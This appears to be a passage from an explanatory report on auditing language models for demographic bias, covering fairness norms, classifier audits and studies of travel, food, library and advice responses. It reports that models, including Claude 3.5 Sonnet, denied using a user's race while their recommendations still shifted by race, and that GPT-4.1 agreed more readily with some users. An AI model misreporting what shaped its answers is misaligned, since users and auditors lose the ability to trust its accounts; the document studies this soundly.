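where M(x) is the distribution of responses that x would get, D is a distance between distributions, such as the total variation distance, and d is how different the two users are for the purpose of the task. If two travellers differ only in ethnicity, and ethnicity is irrelevant to the trip, d is zero and their itineraries must come from the same distribution.

This norm can turn accuracy into a real test. Suppose an auditor decides in advance that ethnicity may justify a distance d of at most 0.1 between otherwise identical travellers. If the two groups are equally common, even the best classifier should be right at most 55% of the time, so a true accuracy of 60% would violate the norm. However, the formula doesn't help the auditor choose d, and people who disagree about whether to recommend soul food to Black travellers are disagreeing about that choice.

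(Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between consistency and adapting to context, and cite a 2020 paper by Reuben Binns. Binns actually argued that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle, and that the apparent conflict comes from applying the measures too bluntly.)

A norm based on disclosure would let a model adapt only to what users tell it for that purpose. A user who asks for universities and adds "keep in mind, I am Black" probably wants the answer to reflect that, but a user who happens to mention a volunteer job that suggests they are Black has not asked the model to take their race into account.

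Other critics object to group-based guesses even when they are well meant and the user has stated the group. A user who mentions their ethnicity has not told the model their tastes. Suppose 40% of Black visitors to Chicago and 20% of other visitors would enjoy a soul food dinner. A model that recommends one to every Black visitor and to nobody else is wrong about 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. It could avoid both errors by asking visitors what they like to eat.

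Eloundou and colleagues give arguments for and against personalising responses based on a user's name. A chatbot cannot reliably infer a user's demographic group from a name, which is a reason to ignore what the name suggests. But an uncertain guess may sometimes be better than none if the goal is to give users the most benefit on average.

### Soul food, safety advice and a warm greeting

The four norms give different verdicts on three differences that auditors have found or suspected.

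| Norm | Soul food for Black travellers | Safety advice for women travelling alone | Warmer greeting for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict parity | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Similar treatment of people alike in relevant respects | Depends on how well ethnicity predicts taste | Allowed where women face different risks | Not allowed |
| Adapting only to what users disclose for the purpose | Allowed if the user offered their ethnicity for planning the trip | Allowed if the user offered their sex for planning the trip | Not allowed |
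| No guesses based on the group | Not allowed unless the user asks for it | Allowed if it reflects real risks and not assumptions about women's wishes | Not allowed |

In the travel audit, the user asks for a plan and then writes "Here are my details", followed by their ethnicity, budget, season and so on. This could be an invitation to use every detail, or a form that the user filled in because it was there. Ren and colleagues cite research suggesting that travellers often prefer familiar food, which makes ethnicity somewhat relevant. But they also object that tourism is partly for meeting other cultures, and that sending people to places linked to their own background works against this.

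The legitimacy of the soul food recommendation depends largely on whether it is one suggestion among nine meals or replaces the other cuisines. The classifier's weights don't show which is the case. "Sushi" has a weight of −1.63 for African American travellers, but each group's weights come from a comparison with all the other groups, including Asian travellers, who got a lot of sushi. The weight could therefore be negative even if African American travellers got as much sushi as White travellers did.

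Only some differences in safety advice are legitimate personalisation. Only women can stay in a women-only hostel, so sex is plainly relevant to recommending one. Pickpocket warnings are as useful to men as to women, yet "safety" has the largest weight of any word for men, and it is negative (−3.75). If the models left such warnings out for men, men got worse advice. Telling women to stay in after dark would restrict what they do. An auditor has to read the advice to know which of these is happening.

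A warmer greeting has the weakest justification and usually the lowest stakes. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT answered "hi" from Jack with "Hey Jack! How's it going?" and from Jill with "Hi Jill! How is your day going?", and few people would complain about either. But Eloundou and colleagues found that ChatGPT used slightly friendlier and slightly simpler language with users who had female-sounding names. If an engineer called Jill gets a simpler explanation than an engineer called Jack, she may miss information she needs. So when one group gets warmer replies, researchers have reason to check whether those replies also contain less information.

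### When the user reveals their race without offering it

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested whether models treat users who offer their race differently from users who merely reveal it. They sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven then-current models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, asking for recommendations of universities or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race. Others hinted at it through dialect or something the models associated with a race, such as a sport or an organisation. The rest gave no hint. For every recommended place, the researchers looked up the share of its students or residents who were of the user's race, then averaged the shares.

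If the models followed the disclosure norm, their recommendations would change only when users stated their race. Stating race had the largest effect, except for White users, whose recommendations barely changed. But sports, organisations and other associations also had a consistent effect. Dialect had a small effect that was only occasionally significant.

The researchers then asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. For the neighbourhoods Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended, the table shows the average percentage of residents who share the user's race.

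| User | Revealed no race | Revealed race, and the model denied using it | Revealed race, and the model acknowledged using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| Hispanic | 32.6 | 38.7 | 47.2 |
| Asian | 9.9 | 12.9 | 17.5 |
| White | 42.6 | 42.4 | 50.0 |

When Claude denied using race, its recommendations to Black, Hispanic and Asian users still shifted towards their own group. Most denials came when the user's race was hinted at rather than stated, since the models nearly always acknowledged using a stated race unless the user was White, but acknowledged using a hinted one at most 7.7% of the time. Kantharuban and colleagues report such hidden shifts for every model, though some were negligible. When GPT-4o Mini denied using race, the universities it recommended to Black users had 11.18% Black students on average, compared with 11.17% when users revealed nothing.

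These results also pose a problem for strict parity. Users who revealed no race got much the same recommendations as users who said they were White. Removing every sign of identity would remove the stereotypes but leave everyone with a default that resembles the advice for White users. Users of other races would then have to reveal more about themselves to get advice that fits them equally well. This argument relies on the same assumption as the researchers' measure, that a place fits a user better if more people of the same race live or study there. The measure does not show whether the universities were good, affordable or likely to admit the applicant.

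The models' reasons are harder to defend than their recommendations. Even when dialect was the only difference between applicants, the models emphasised lenient admissions more for Hispanic applicants and part-time work more for Black applicants. The users had given no grounds for these assumptions about ability and money. A less clear case is the word "agricultural", which was typical of recommendations to Black applicants when users stated their race. It looks like a crude stereotype, but it may come partly from names such as Florida Agricultural and Mechanical University, a historically Black university that a Black applicant might well want to hear about.

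Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that a model should adapt to race only when the user wants it to, and should always disclose when it has done so. They are especially wary about housing, because American lenders and officials long kept Black families out of certain neighbourhoods, and a model that guesses where a Black user would like to live could help preserve that segregation.

### How OpenAI decided which differences were harmful

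Eloundou and colleagues tried to separate harmful differences from the rest. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of that user's chats. After replaying real first messages under different names, the researchers used GPT-4o as a rater. It saw the request and two responses, one generated for a female name and one for a male name, and chose one of three options:

- giving the first response to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype
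- giving them the other way round would be a harmful stereotype
- neither would be

Eloundou and colleagues did not tell the rater who had received which response. In earlier trials they did, and it rated nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the labels. This supports hiding the groups from whoever interprets the differences, as with the lists of predictive words.

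Because the responses vary at random, a stereotypical pair can also arise when the name has no effect. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from another:

net score = share of pairs that match a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that match it in reverse

In the first section's example, ChatGPT was asked for five "ECE" projects. It suggested education projects to Anthony 5% of the time and to Ashley about half the time, and otherwise suggested engineering. If the rater objects whenever the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, that happens in 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%, so the net score is 0.45. The total variation distance between Ashley's and Anthony's responses is also 0.45, which would allow a classifier to reach 72.5% accuracy. Unlike the distance, the net score has a sign, so it would be −0.45 if the two rates were swapped.

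Very few requests are like this one. Across random English prompts, the net score for harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. It was highest for requests to write a story, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmful stereotypes about race were generally rarer than those about gender, but slightly more common in travel. This gives slight independent support to the concern behind the travel audit.

OpenAI's public summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), adds that the rater agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender but less often about race, so the low rates for race are less reliable. The rater's instructions never define "harmful stereotype", so the standard is whatever GPT-4o and the human raters took it to mean. OpenAI acknowledges that the definition needs more work.

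### A difference of taste or of health

Both of those studies used models from 2024. In *Yuki Gets Sushi, David Gets Steak?*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used some newer ones, up to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stated what they would count as bias before presenting any results. They count a difference between groups as bias only if it is systematic, concerns the quality of the recommendations, and would reinforce or widen existing health inequalities, so recommending different foods to different groups is not enough on its own.

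The researchers gave eight models a menu of 780 main courses from 78 American restaurant chains and asked them to recommend one dish for a customer identified only by name. They used 320 names typical of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian women and men, asked 50 times for each name, and shuffled the menu every time. Because the dishes on the menu were always the same, any difference had to come from the models' choices. The researchers then compared each recommended dish with American dietary guidelines. The table shows the percentage of Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations that failed each standard.

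| Dish has | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 700 kcal | 23.4 | 27.5 | 34.8 | 29.4 | 20.4 | 37.1 |
| More than 960 mg of sodium | 28.1 | 38.3 | 44.5 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 39.4 |
| More than 5 g of saturated fat | 58.9 | 58.1 | 66.4 | 69.1 | 47.6 | 78.7 |
| Less than 2.5 g of fibre | 58.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 66.7 |

Men got dishes with too many calories and too much saturated fat much more often than women, but women were more likely to get too little fibre. The ranking of the groups therefore depends partly on the nutrient. Wei and colleagues treat a lack of fibre as the smaller risk. Results were worse for Hispanic and Black names than for White names on all four standards, though the difference in fibre was slight for Hispanic names.

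The nutrient figures show whether a food stereotype leads to less healthy recommendations for some groups. One of the smaller models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, most often recommended miso salmon for Asian names, a steak fajita quesadilla for Hispanic names and an "Ultimate Burger" for Black names. These choices violate strict parity, and all are guesses from a name alone. If the dishes were equally healthy, the guesses would still be stereotypes, but they would not count as bias under the researchers' norm. A classifier could tell the groups apart equally well whether or not the dishes were equally healthy.

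Men's higher calorie needs do not fully explain the difference, because significant gaps remained when Wei and colleagues repeated the analysis for calories and protein with separate limits for each sex. The customer asked for neither a healthy dish nor a hearty one, so the request does not justify choosing a hearty one. In a printed example of the DeepSeek model's reasoning, it takes Flor to be a Hispanic man who would like a "robust and hearty meal", though Flor is usually a woman's name in Spanish.

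The check with the neutral names Alex, Jordan and Taylor is less reassuring than the researchers suggest. They report close results for the three names, but for cholesterol, Gemini 2.0 Flash's figure was 50.1% for Alex and 65.5% for Jordan, a gap as large as the one between White and Black names for the same model. Individual names evidently affect the results a good deal. This probably does not explain the racial gaps, because each racial group's figure averages dozens of names, but three neutral names are too few to rule out much.

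When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered without reasoning first, it recommended dishes above 700 kcal to men 37 percentage points more often than to women. With reasoning, that gap fell to 17 points, while the gap between Hispanic and White names stayed at about 11 points.

### When the groups ought to differ

In some tasks, a model fails if its responses do not differ between groups. Researchers sometimes ask language models to play members of a demographic group, for instance to try out a survey. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models answer as members of different groups, and decided in advance how the responses in each task should differ. Answers to survey questions should differ between groups in the same way as real people's answers do. Self-descriptions and social media bios should not differ merely because of race or gender, since there is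 little evidence that one can distinguish real people's self-descriptions by race or gender alone.

For the self-descriptions and bios, the researchers used 15 groups, such as Hispanic women and White nonbinary people. They removed identity words that the models had repeated from the prompt, then trained classifiers to tell one group's texts from all the others. In line with their norm, they treat lower accuracy as better. The accuracy was above 90%, which could be a sign of stereotyping, but they add that it may also mean the responses "remain specific to each demographic group rather than being homogenized".

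Accuracy alone cannot show that a difference between groups is legitimate personalisation. A model could write the same bio for every Hispanic woman and another for every Black man, and the classifier would be perfect even though there was no variety within each group. Lutz and colleagues measured that variety separately and found the least among nonbinary personas, whose texts also had the most words that set them apart from men's. Classifier accuracy ranked the groups almost the opposite way from these measures of stereotyping, with nonbinary personas the hardest to recognise and White and male personas the easiest.

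The 90% accuracy may be unimpressive. If the 15 groups were equally common and the researchers did not balance each group against the rest, a classifier that always answered "some other group" would be right 93% of the time.

The survey task had a better standard, because the researchers could compare the models' answers with those of real Americans in each group. Two of the five models were further from the real answers than random answers. An auditor therefore has to check that a model reproduces the right differences where groups ought to differ.

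### Questions to ask about a difference

An auditor who finds a difference can work through five questions. Only the last two are mainly about measurement.

1. Did the user offer the identity for this use? A name at the bottom of an email is there to sign it. An auditor can follow Kantharuban and colleagues and send the same request with the identity offered, hinted at and absent. If a hint changes the response nearly as much as an offer does, the model is not waiting to be asked.

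2. Is the identity relevant to the request? Sex is relevant to a women-only hostel, and race is irrelevant to the population of a city in 1963. For cases in between, such as food, the auditor should say how strong the link would have to be.

3. Do members of the group want the change? Ren and colleagues relied on general research about tourists. A more direct test would show Black travellers two itineraries, one written for a Black traveller and one for a traveller of unstated ethnicity, and ask which they prefer without telling them which is which. The answers will vary, so the share who dislike the adapted version matters as well as the majority view.

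4. Is the quality equal? A less accurate answer is not personalisation, even if the user offered the information. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) describes an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which models answered factual questions less accurately for users described as less educated, less proficient in English or from outside the United States. In *Dr. Bias* (2025), the medical advice for women and men was about equally readable, but the advice for Indigenous patients was consistently harder to read. Simpler wording can help some patients, but it is difficult to think of a reason why Indigenous patients would want harder wording.

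5. Does the change narrow the user's options? When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended were home to only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure was over 50%. The auditor should compare the range of recommendations with the range for users who state no race, because some models recommend the same few places to everybody. Adding a museum of Black history to an itinerary leaves the traveller with more to choose from, provided that the Metropolitan Museum is still on the list.

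## Does accuracy near chance show equal treatment?

Accuracy near chance is weak evidence of equal treatment. A classifier can beat chance only if the language model registers the identity cue, responds differently because of it often enough, and does so in a way the classifier can detect. If any of these conditions fails, accuracy stays near chance even if some users get worse answers. In 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that if all three of their classifiers performed at chance, "we can be confident" that the replies contain no systematic group-related patterns. Their results for Llama-3.1 suggest that this claim is too strong.

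### Classifiers that miss an obvious difference

Guessing "woman" whenever one of Llama-3.1's academic library replies contains "dear" would be right 58.9% of the time, as calculated earlier. The table compares this rule with the audits' trained classifiers. The first row is calculated from the published percentages and does not appear in either audit.

| Method of guessing sex | 2025 audit | 2026 follow-up |
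|---|---|---|
| "Woman" if the reply contains "dear" | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Logistic regression | 55.00% | 53.64% |
| Neural network | 51.96% | 51.92% |
| Decision trees | 52.32% | 55.76% |

The one-word rule is more accurate than every trained classifier. The neural network was within two points of chance both times and passed neither significance test. An auditor who had run only the neural network would have reported no difference between women and men, although the gap in the use of "dear" is about nine standard errors. The decision trees' low accuracy is more surprising, because a tree can reproduce the rule with a single split on whether the reply contains "dear". The trees probably also learned accidental patterns in the other words that did not hold in new replies.

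Adding more classifiers reduces this risk but does not remove it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to process text so that a second network, the adversary, could not predict the writer's demographic group. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same data did substantially better. Developers do not normally train a chatbot to defeat a particular classifier, so an ordinary audit is less likely to be this misleading. The risk would grow if a developer adjusted a model until it passed a published audit.

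### Harm that is too rare to detect

Even an ideal classifier will stay close to chance if the harm is rare. In the earlier example of a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose to 1% of women and otherwise treats women and men alike, no classifier can be right more than 50.5% of the time.

An auditor with an ideal classifier would need about 62,000 test replies to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 50.5% accuracy from 50%. Counting the dangerous answers would require far fewer replies. Among 1,250 replies to women and 1,250 to men, an auditor would expect 12 or 13 dangerous answers, all to women. If sex made no difference, the chance of 12 such answers all going to women would be about 1 in 4,000.

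A 1% rate can still affect many people. If a million women asked the chatbot about a dose, 10,000 would get dangerous advice. Eloundou and colleagues raise a similar concern about ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. They note that biases linked to users' names could reinforce stereotypes overall even if no single user noticed them.

### Names that barely signal race

In the library audits, a reply could depend on a patron's race only through the name, because the question and the patron's role were random. A classifier therefore cannot guess race from the replies any better than an ideal classifier could guess it from the names. This limit is low because only the surnames were linked to race, and many American surnames are common in several groups.

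Suppose that 30% of patrons have a surname that reveals their race label with certainty, and the other surnames reveal nothing. With six groups, the best possible accuracy from the names is

30% + 70% / 6 = 41.7%

Suppose the chatbot recognises the revealing surnames and gives one in ten of the patrons who have them a reply that only their group receives. Only 3% of all replies then reveal the patron's group, so the best possible accuracy is 3% + 97% / 6, or 19.2%. That is 2.5 points above chance, a margin that the significance test in the 2025 audit would usually have missed. If the emails had stated race outright and the chatbot had reacted at the same one-in-ten rate, the accuracy could have reached 25%.

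An auditor can measure the ceiling by training a classifier on the names alone. Names are easy to sample, so the training set can be very large. For the library audits, the auditor could also calculate the ceiling from the census table by always guessing the group in which each surname is most common. The auditor can then compare the margin for the replies with the margin for the names. In the example, these are 2.5 and 25 points, which correctly implies that the chatbot treated one in ten of the recognisable patrons differently.

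The ceiling for sex is much higher, because most first names clearly suggest a sex. GPT-4o's chance-level result for sex is therefore better evidence of equal treatment than its chance-level result for race.

A language model may also infer less from a name than the census table would allow. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1 8B, one of the models in the library audits, to guess users' race. Their paper, *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, is apparently an earlier version of their comparison of identity cues. The table below shows how often the model correctly identified users whom the prompt presented as Black.

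| Cue in the prompt | Black users identified |
|---|---|
| Outright statement | 99.4% |
| Dialect | 14.8% |
| First name | 4.8% to 11.5% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1% to 1.7% |

Without an outright statement, the model nearly always guessed "White". The names in this test were the ones most strongly associated with Black Americans, whereas the first names in the library emails had no connection with race. Llama-3.1 may therefore have treated Black and White patrons alike simply because it could not tell them apart. (Surnames such as Nguyen or Garcia may be much clearer signals, but the test covered only Black and White users.)

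The guess a model gives when asked may not reflect what affects its answers. But Tonneau and colleagues also found that the model's advice depended more on the race it guessed than on the race the cue was meant to signal. So if a model does not recognise a cue, an audit that relies on that cue will probably find little evidence of bias.

### What word counts leave out

The library classifiers could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The population question used about thirty cities, so each city comes up in only about 1% of the academic replies, and its population figures would almost certainly be too rare to be among the 50 to 120 words that the classifiers used. If a model gave White patrons the right figures and Black patrons wrong ones, the classifiers would probably not detect the difference.

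Word counts ignore order, so a classifier also could not distinguish a reply about recovering an email account that puts the safety warning before the risky step from one that puts it after. In the 2026 follow-up, Wang and colleagues removed common English words before counting, and the usual lists of such words include "not". With such a list, "share the code" and "do not share the code" would have the same word counts.

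Researchers can avoid these problems by asking questions whose answers are easy to compare. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) did this for five kinds of advice in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, along with each person's stated gender, ethnicity, age and other traits. They placed each conversation before each test question, as if the same person had then asked it. The models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, had to answer "yes" or "no", or name a salary. The questions gave all the relevant facts, and a doctor checked that the medical answers should not depend on the patient's demographic group.

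The table shows the main differences that held on average across the questions of each kind.

| Advice | Average differences |
|---|---|
| Medical | Both models told most non-White groups to seek care more often than White users, and older users less often than younger ones. Qwen3 told non-binary users to seek care less often than men. |
| Salary | Both models suggested lower salaries to non-White users than to White users. Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men. The largest gap was just over $400. |
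| Legal | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers than men. Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than White users, and users of mixed ethnicity less favourable ones. |
| Government benefits | Both models told women and non-binary users that they were eligible less often than men. |
| Politically charged facts | Both models gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black users. |

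For some kinds of advice, a model's answers differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. That share overstates how often ordinary advice would change, because Kearney and colleagues selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. About 5% of questions would also show a significant difference by chance. The differences were often small, and a $400 difference matters little next to most annual salaries.

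A classifier audit could easily miss such differences. Kearney and colleagues compared the probability that the model would answer "yes", so they could detect a small shift. If that probability were 60% for women and 64% for men, a classifier given only the answers could be right at most 52% of the time. Differences on separate questions can also cancel out. The researchers worded the questions so that "yes" was not generally the more favourable answer. A model biased against women would then say "no" to them too often on some questions and "yes" too often on others. Across all the questions, "yes" could be equally common for both sexes, and a classifier given the answers without the questions could be right exactly 50% of the time.

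The study is less convincing about the cause. People chose what to talk about in the earlier conversations, and some may have stated their identity. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the general type of conversation but not its exact subject, so the models may have reacted to what people discussed as well as how they wrote. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the results for them may not apply to Black Americans.

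### Differences that develop during a conversation

Each simulated library patron received one reply, so the audits could not detect differences that appear only in longer conversations. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1 and two companion services, Character.AI and Replika. A language model sorted the users' messages into five categories, such as distress or asking for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

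When users expressed distress about outside events, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question if the user had scored high for depression, anxiety and loneliness before the study. When users expressed a significant belief, it was 19 points more likely to agree with women than with men. Over four weeks, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 points a week when users described inner distress.

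A large difference in one situation can almost disappear in an average over all replies. If messages about outside distress made up a tenth of a conversation, a gap of 27 points on those messages would change the overall share of follow-up questions by 2.7 points. A classifier that relied on this difference alone could be at most 51.4% accurate. Word counts would also omit question marks, making follow-up questions harder to detect.

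Chu and colleagues treat all comparisons between user groups as exploratory because some groups were small. The difference between women and men was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference for high-risk users remained significant after the main correction but not after the strictest one. People with more severe problems may also have written different messages within the same category.

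The researchers argue that audits of single outputs cannot detect these patterns. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain a system's behaviour, but it predicted replies in new conversations only about as well as simple counts for each kind of message. An auditor could therefore probably find most of these differences without it, by sorting messages by kind and comparing groups within each kind.

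### A different cue can change the result

A null result applies only to the cue the auditor used. The best-known example is dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English or Standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. For 2,019 of the tweets, they used pairs with the same meaning, so only the dialect differed.

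When researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant", but when they gave it only text in African American English, its strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy". An audit that stated race would have missed this prejudice. Training with human feedback improved what the models said about African Americans but had no clear effect on the models' response to the dialect.

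Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to judge imaginary defendants, using one text by each defendant as the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. These are serious differences, but a classifier that saw only the decisions could guess the dialect with at most 53.3% accuracy from the verdicts and 52.5% from the sentences. Both figures are closer to chance than the accuracy for sex in Llama-3.1's library replies, where the main difference was a greeting.

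The models in that study are old, but later work has found similar prejudice in newer ones. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini by having them rate the same pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the African American English versions less favourably, and the gap usually widened when they were given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average difference, measured relative to its spread, grew by about 52%. Some of the traits, such as "articulation", partly describe the language itself, and showing two versions together encourages a model to contrast them. Even so, an audit that collects one response per user may underestimate the bias of a system that ranks several people at once. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues,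 Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, so an auditor cannot assume that stating a person's identity always hides a model's prejudice.

In some tasks, identical responses may be the problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) finds that six models all preferred to continue African American English texts in Standard American English. For example, most of the models preferred to continue a tweet that begins "But I ain't doing no dishes" with "I'm going to" rather than "Imma". If a writing assistant continued everybody's text in Standard American English, a classifier might not be able to identify the writers' groups from the continuations, even though the assistant had changed the dialect only of those writing in African American English.

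Tonneau and colleagues describe this dependence on the cue as a lack of construct validity, meaning that a test does not measure what it is supposed to measure. If the cues all measured how a model treats Black users, they should lead to similar conclusions. But names and earlier conversations usually suggested almost no average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and outright statements often suggested one. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested that Black users got more favourable answers and others the opposite.

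Agreement between different lists of Black names is also little evidence about race. The shifts these lists caused in the model's answers correlated at about 0.99, but so did the shifts for Black and White names. The shifts caused by dialect correlated least with those from the other cues, at about 0.49 on average. This may partly be because dialect changed the wording of the question itself, while the other cues only added text before it.

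Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users would produce and controlling for their other features, such as reading difficulty. For a library, this would mean repeating the audit with emails in African American English and emails in which patrons mention their race. If accuracy were near chance for every version, that would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than a test with names alone.

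### Making a null result informative

An auditor can check whether the audit would detect a difference by planting one in the data. One way is to shuffle the group labels, which removes any real difference, and then edit some of the replies labelled as going to one group. The edit should resemble a harm that matters, such as replacing a good source with a poor one. The auditor edits, say, 10% of that group's replies, runs the complete audit, and repeats the process many times with different replies. If the audit detects the change in only a fifth of the trials, a null result is weak evidence that harms of that size are absent. Repeating the test with larger and smaller percentages shows the smallest difference that the audit can reliably detect.

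Editing replies tests the classifier but not the identity cue. To test both, the auditor can instruct the language model to treat one group differently, for example by beginning every reply with "Certainly" when the patron has a Hispanic name. If the classifier still cannot identify those patrons, either the model does not recognise the names or the classifier misses the word. The library audits included a partial check of this kind, because the classifiers usually detected the patron's role. But the emails stated the role outright, so this does not show that the classifiers would have detected a reaction to a surname.

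The auditor should also decide in advance on the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would matter to users. If a library considers a gap of two percentage points in correct answers unacceptable, the auditor can rule it out only with a confidence interval that lies entirely between −2 and +2 points. With a 90% interval and 90% of answers correct in both groups, the auditor needs about 3,900 replies per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that gap. The library audits had only about 420 population answers per sex for each model. Even if the two groups' results were identical, an auditor with that many answers could rule out only gaps of about 3.4 points or more.

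The limit an auditor can put on the rate of a rare harm depends on how many replies they check. If graders find no dangerous answers in 1,250 replies to women, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.24%, at 95% confidence. A similar limit on classifier accuracy is less useful. Even if an auditor establishes that one classifier is at most 52% accurate, a better classifier could find a larger difference in the same replies.

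A stronger representation of the text can make that less likely. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) adapted text-embedding models, which turn a text into numbers that reflect its meaning as well as its words. Their classifiers were 97.1% accurate at identifying which of five chatbots had written a text, compared with 20% by chance. The differences between chatbots partly survived when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts, so they did not depend only on exact wording. However, Sun and colleagues traced them largely to word frequencies, which simpler classifiers can also use. Differences between two groups of users of the same chatbot are likely to be much subtler, and a large classifier may learn them poorly from 2,000 replies. An auditor should therefore run a large classifier alongside one based on word counts, and test both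 with the same planted differences.

Even a much better text classifier may not detect a wrong population figure for a city in 1963, so the auditor should also score the replies directly. Graders who cannot see the patron's name can check whether each answer is correct, whether the recommended sources exist, and whether the reply answers every part of the question. Wang and colleagues have published the data from their 2025 audit, so someone could probably grade the population answers without generating new replies. The American census takes place every ten years, so the graders would need to agree on an acceptable range for 1963, perhaps based on the 1960 and 1970 figures, before comparing the groups.
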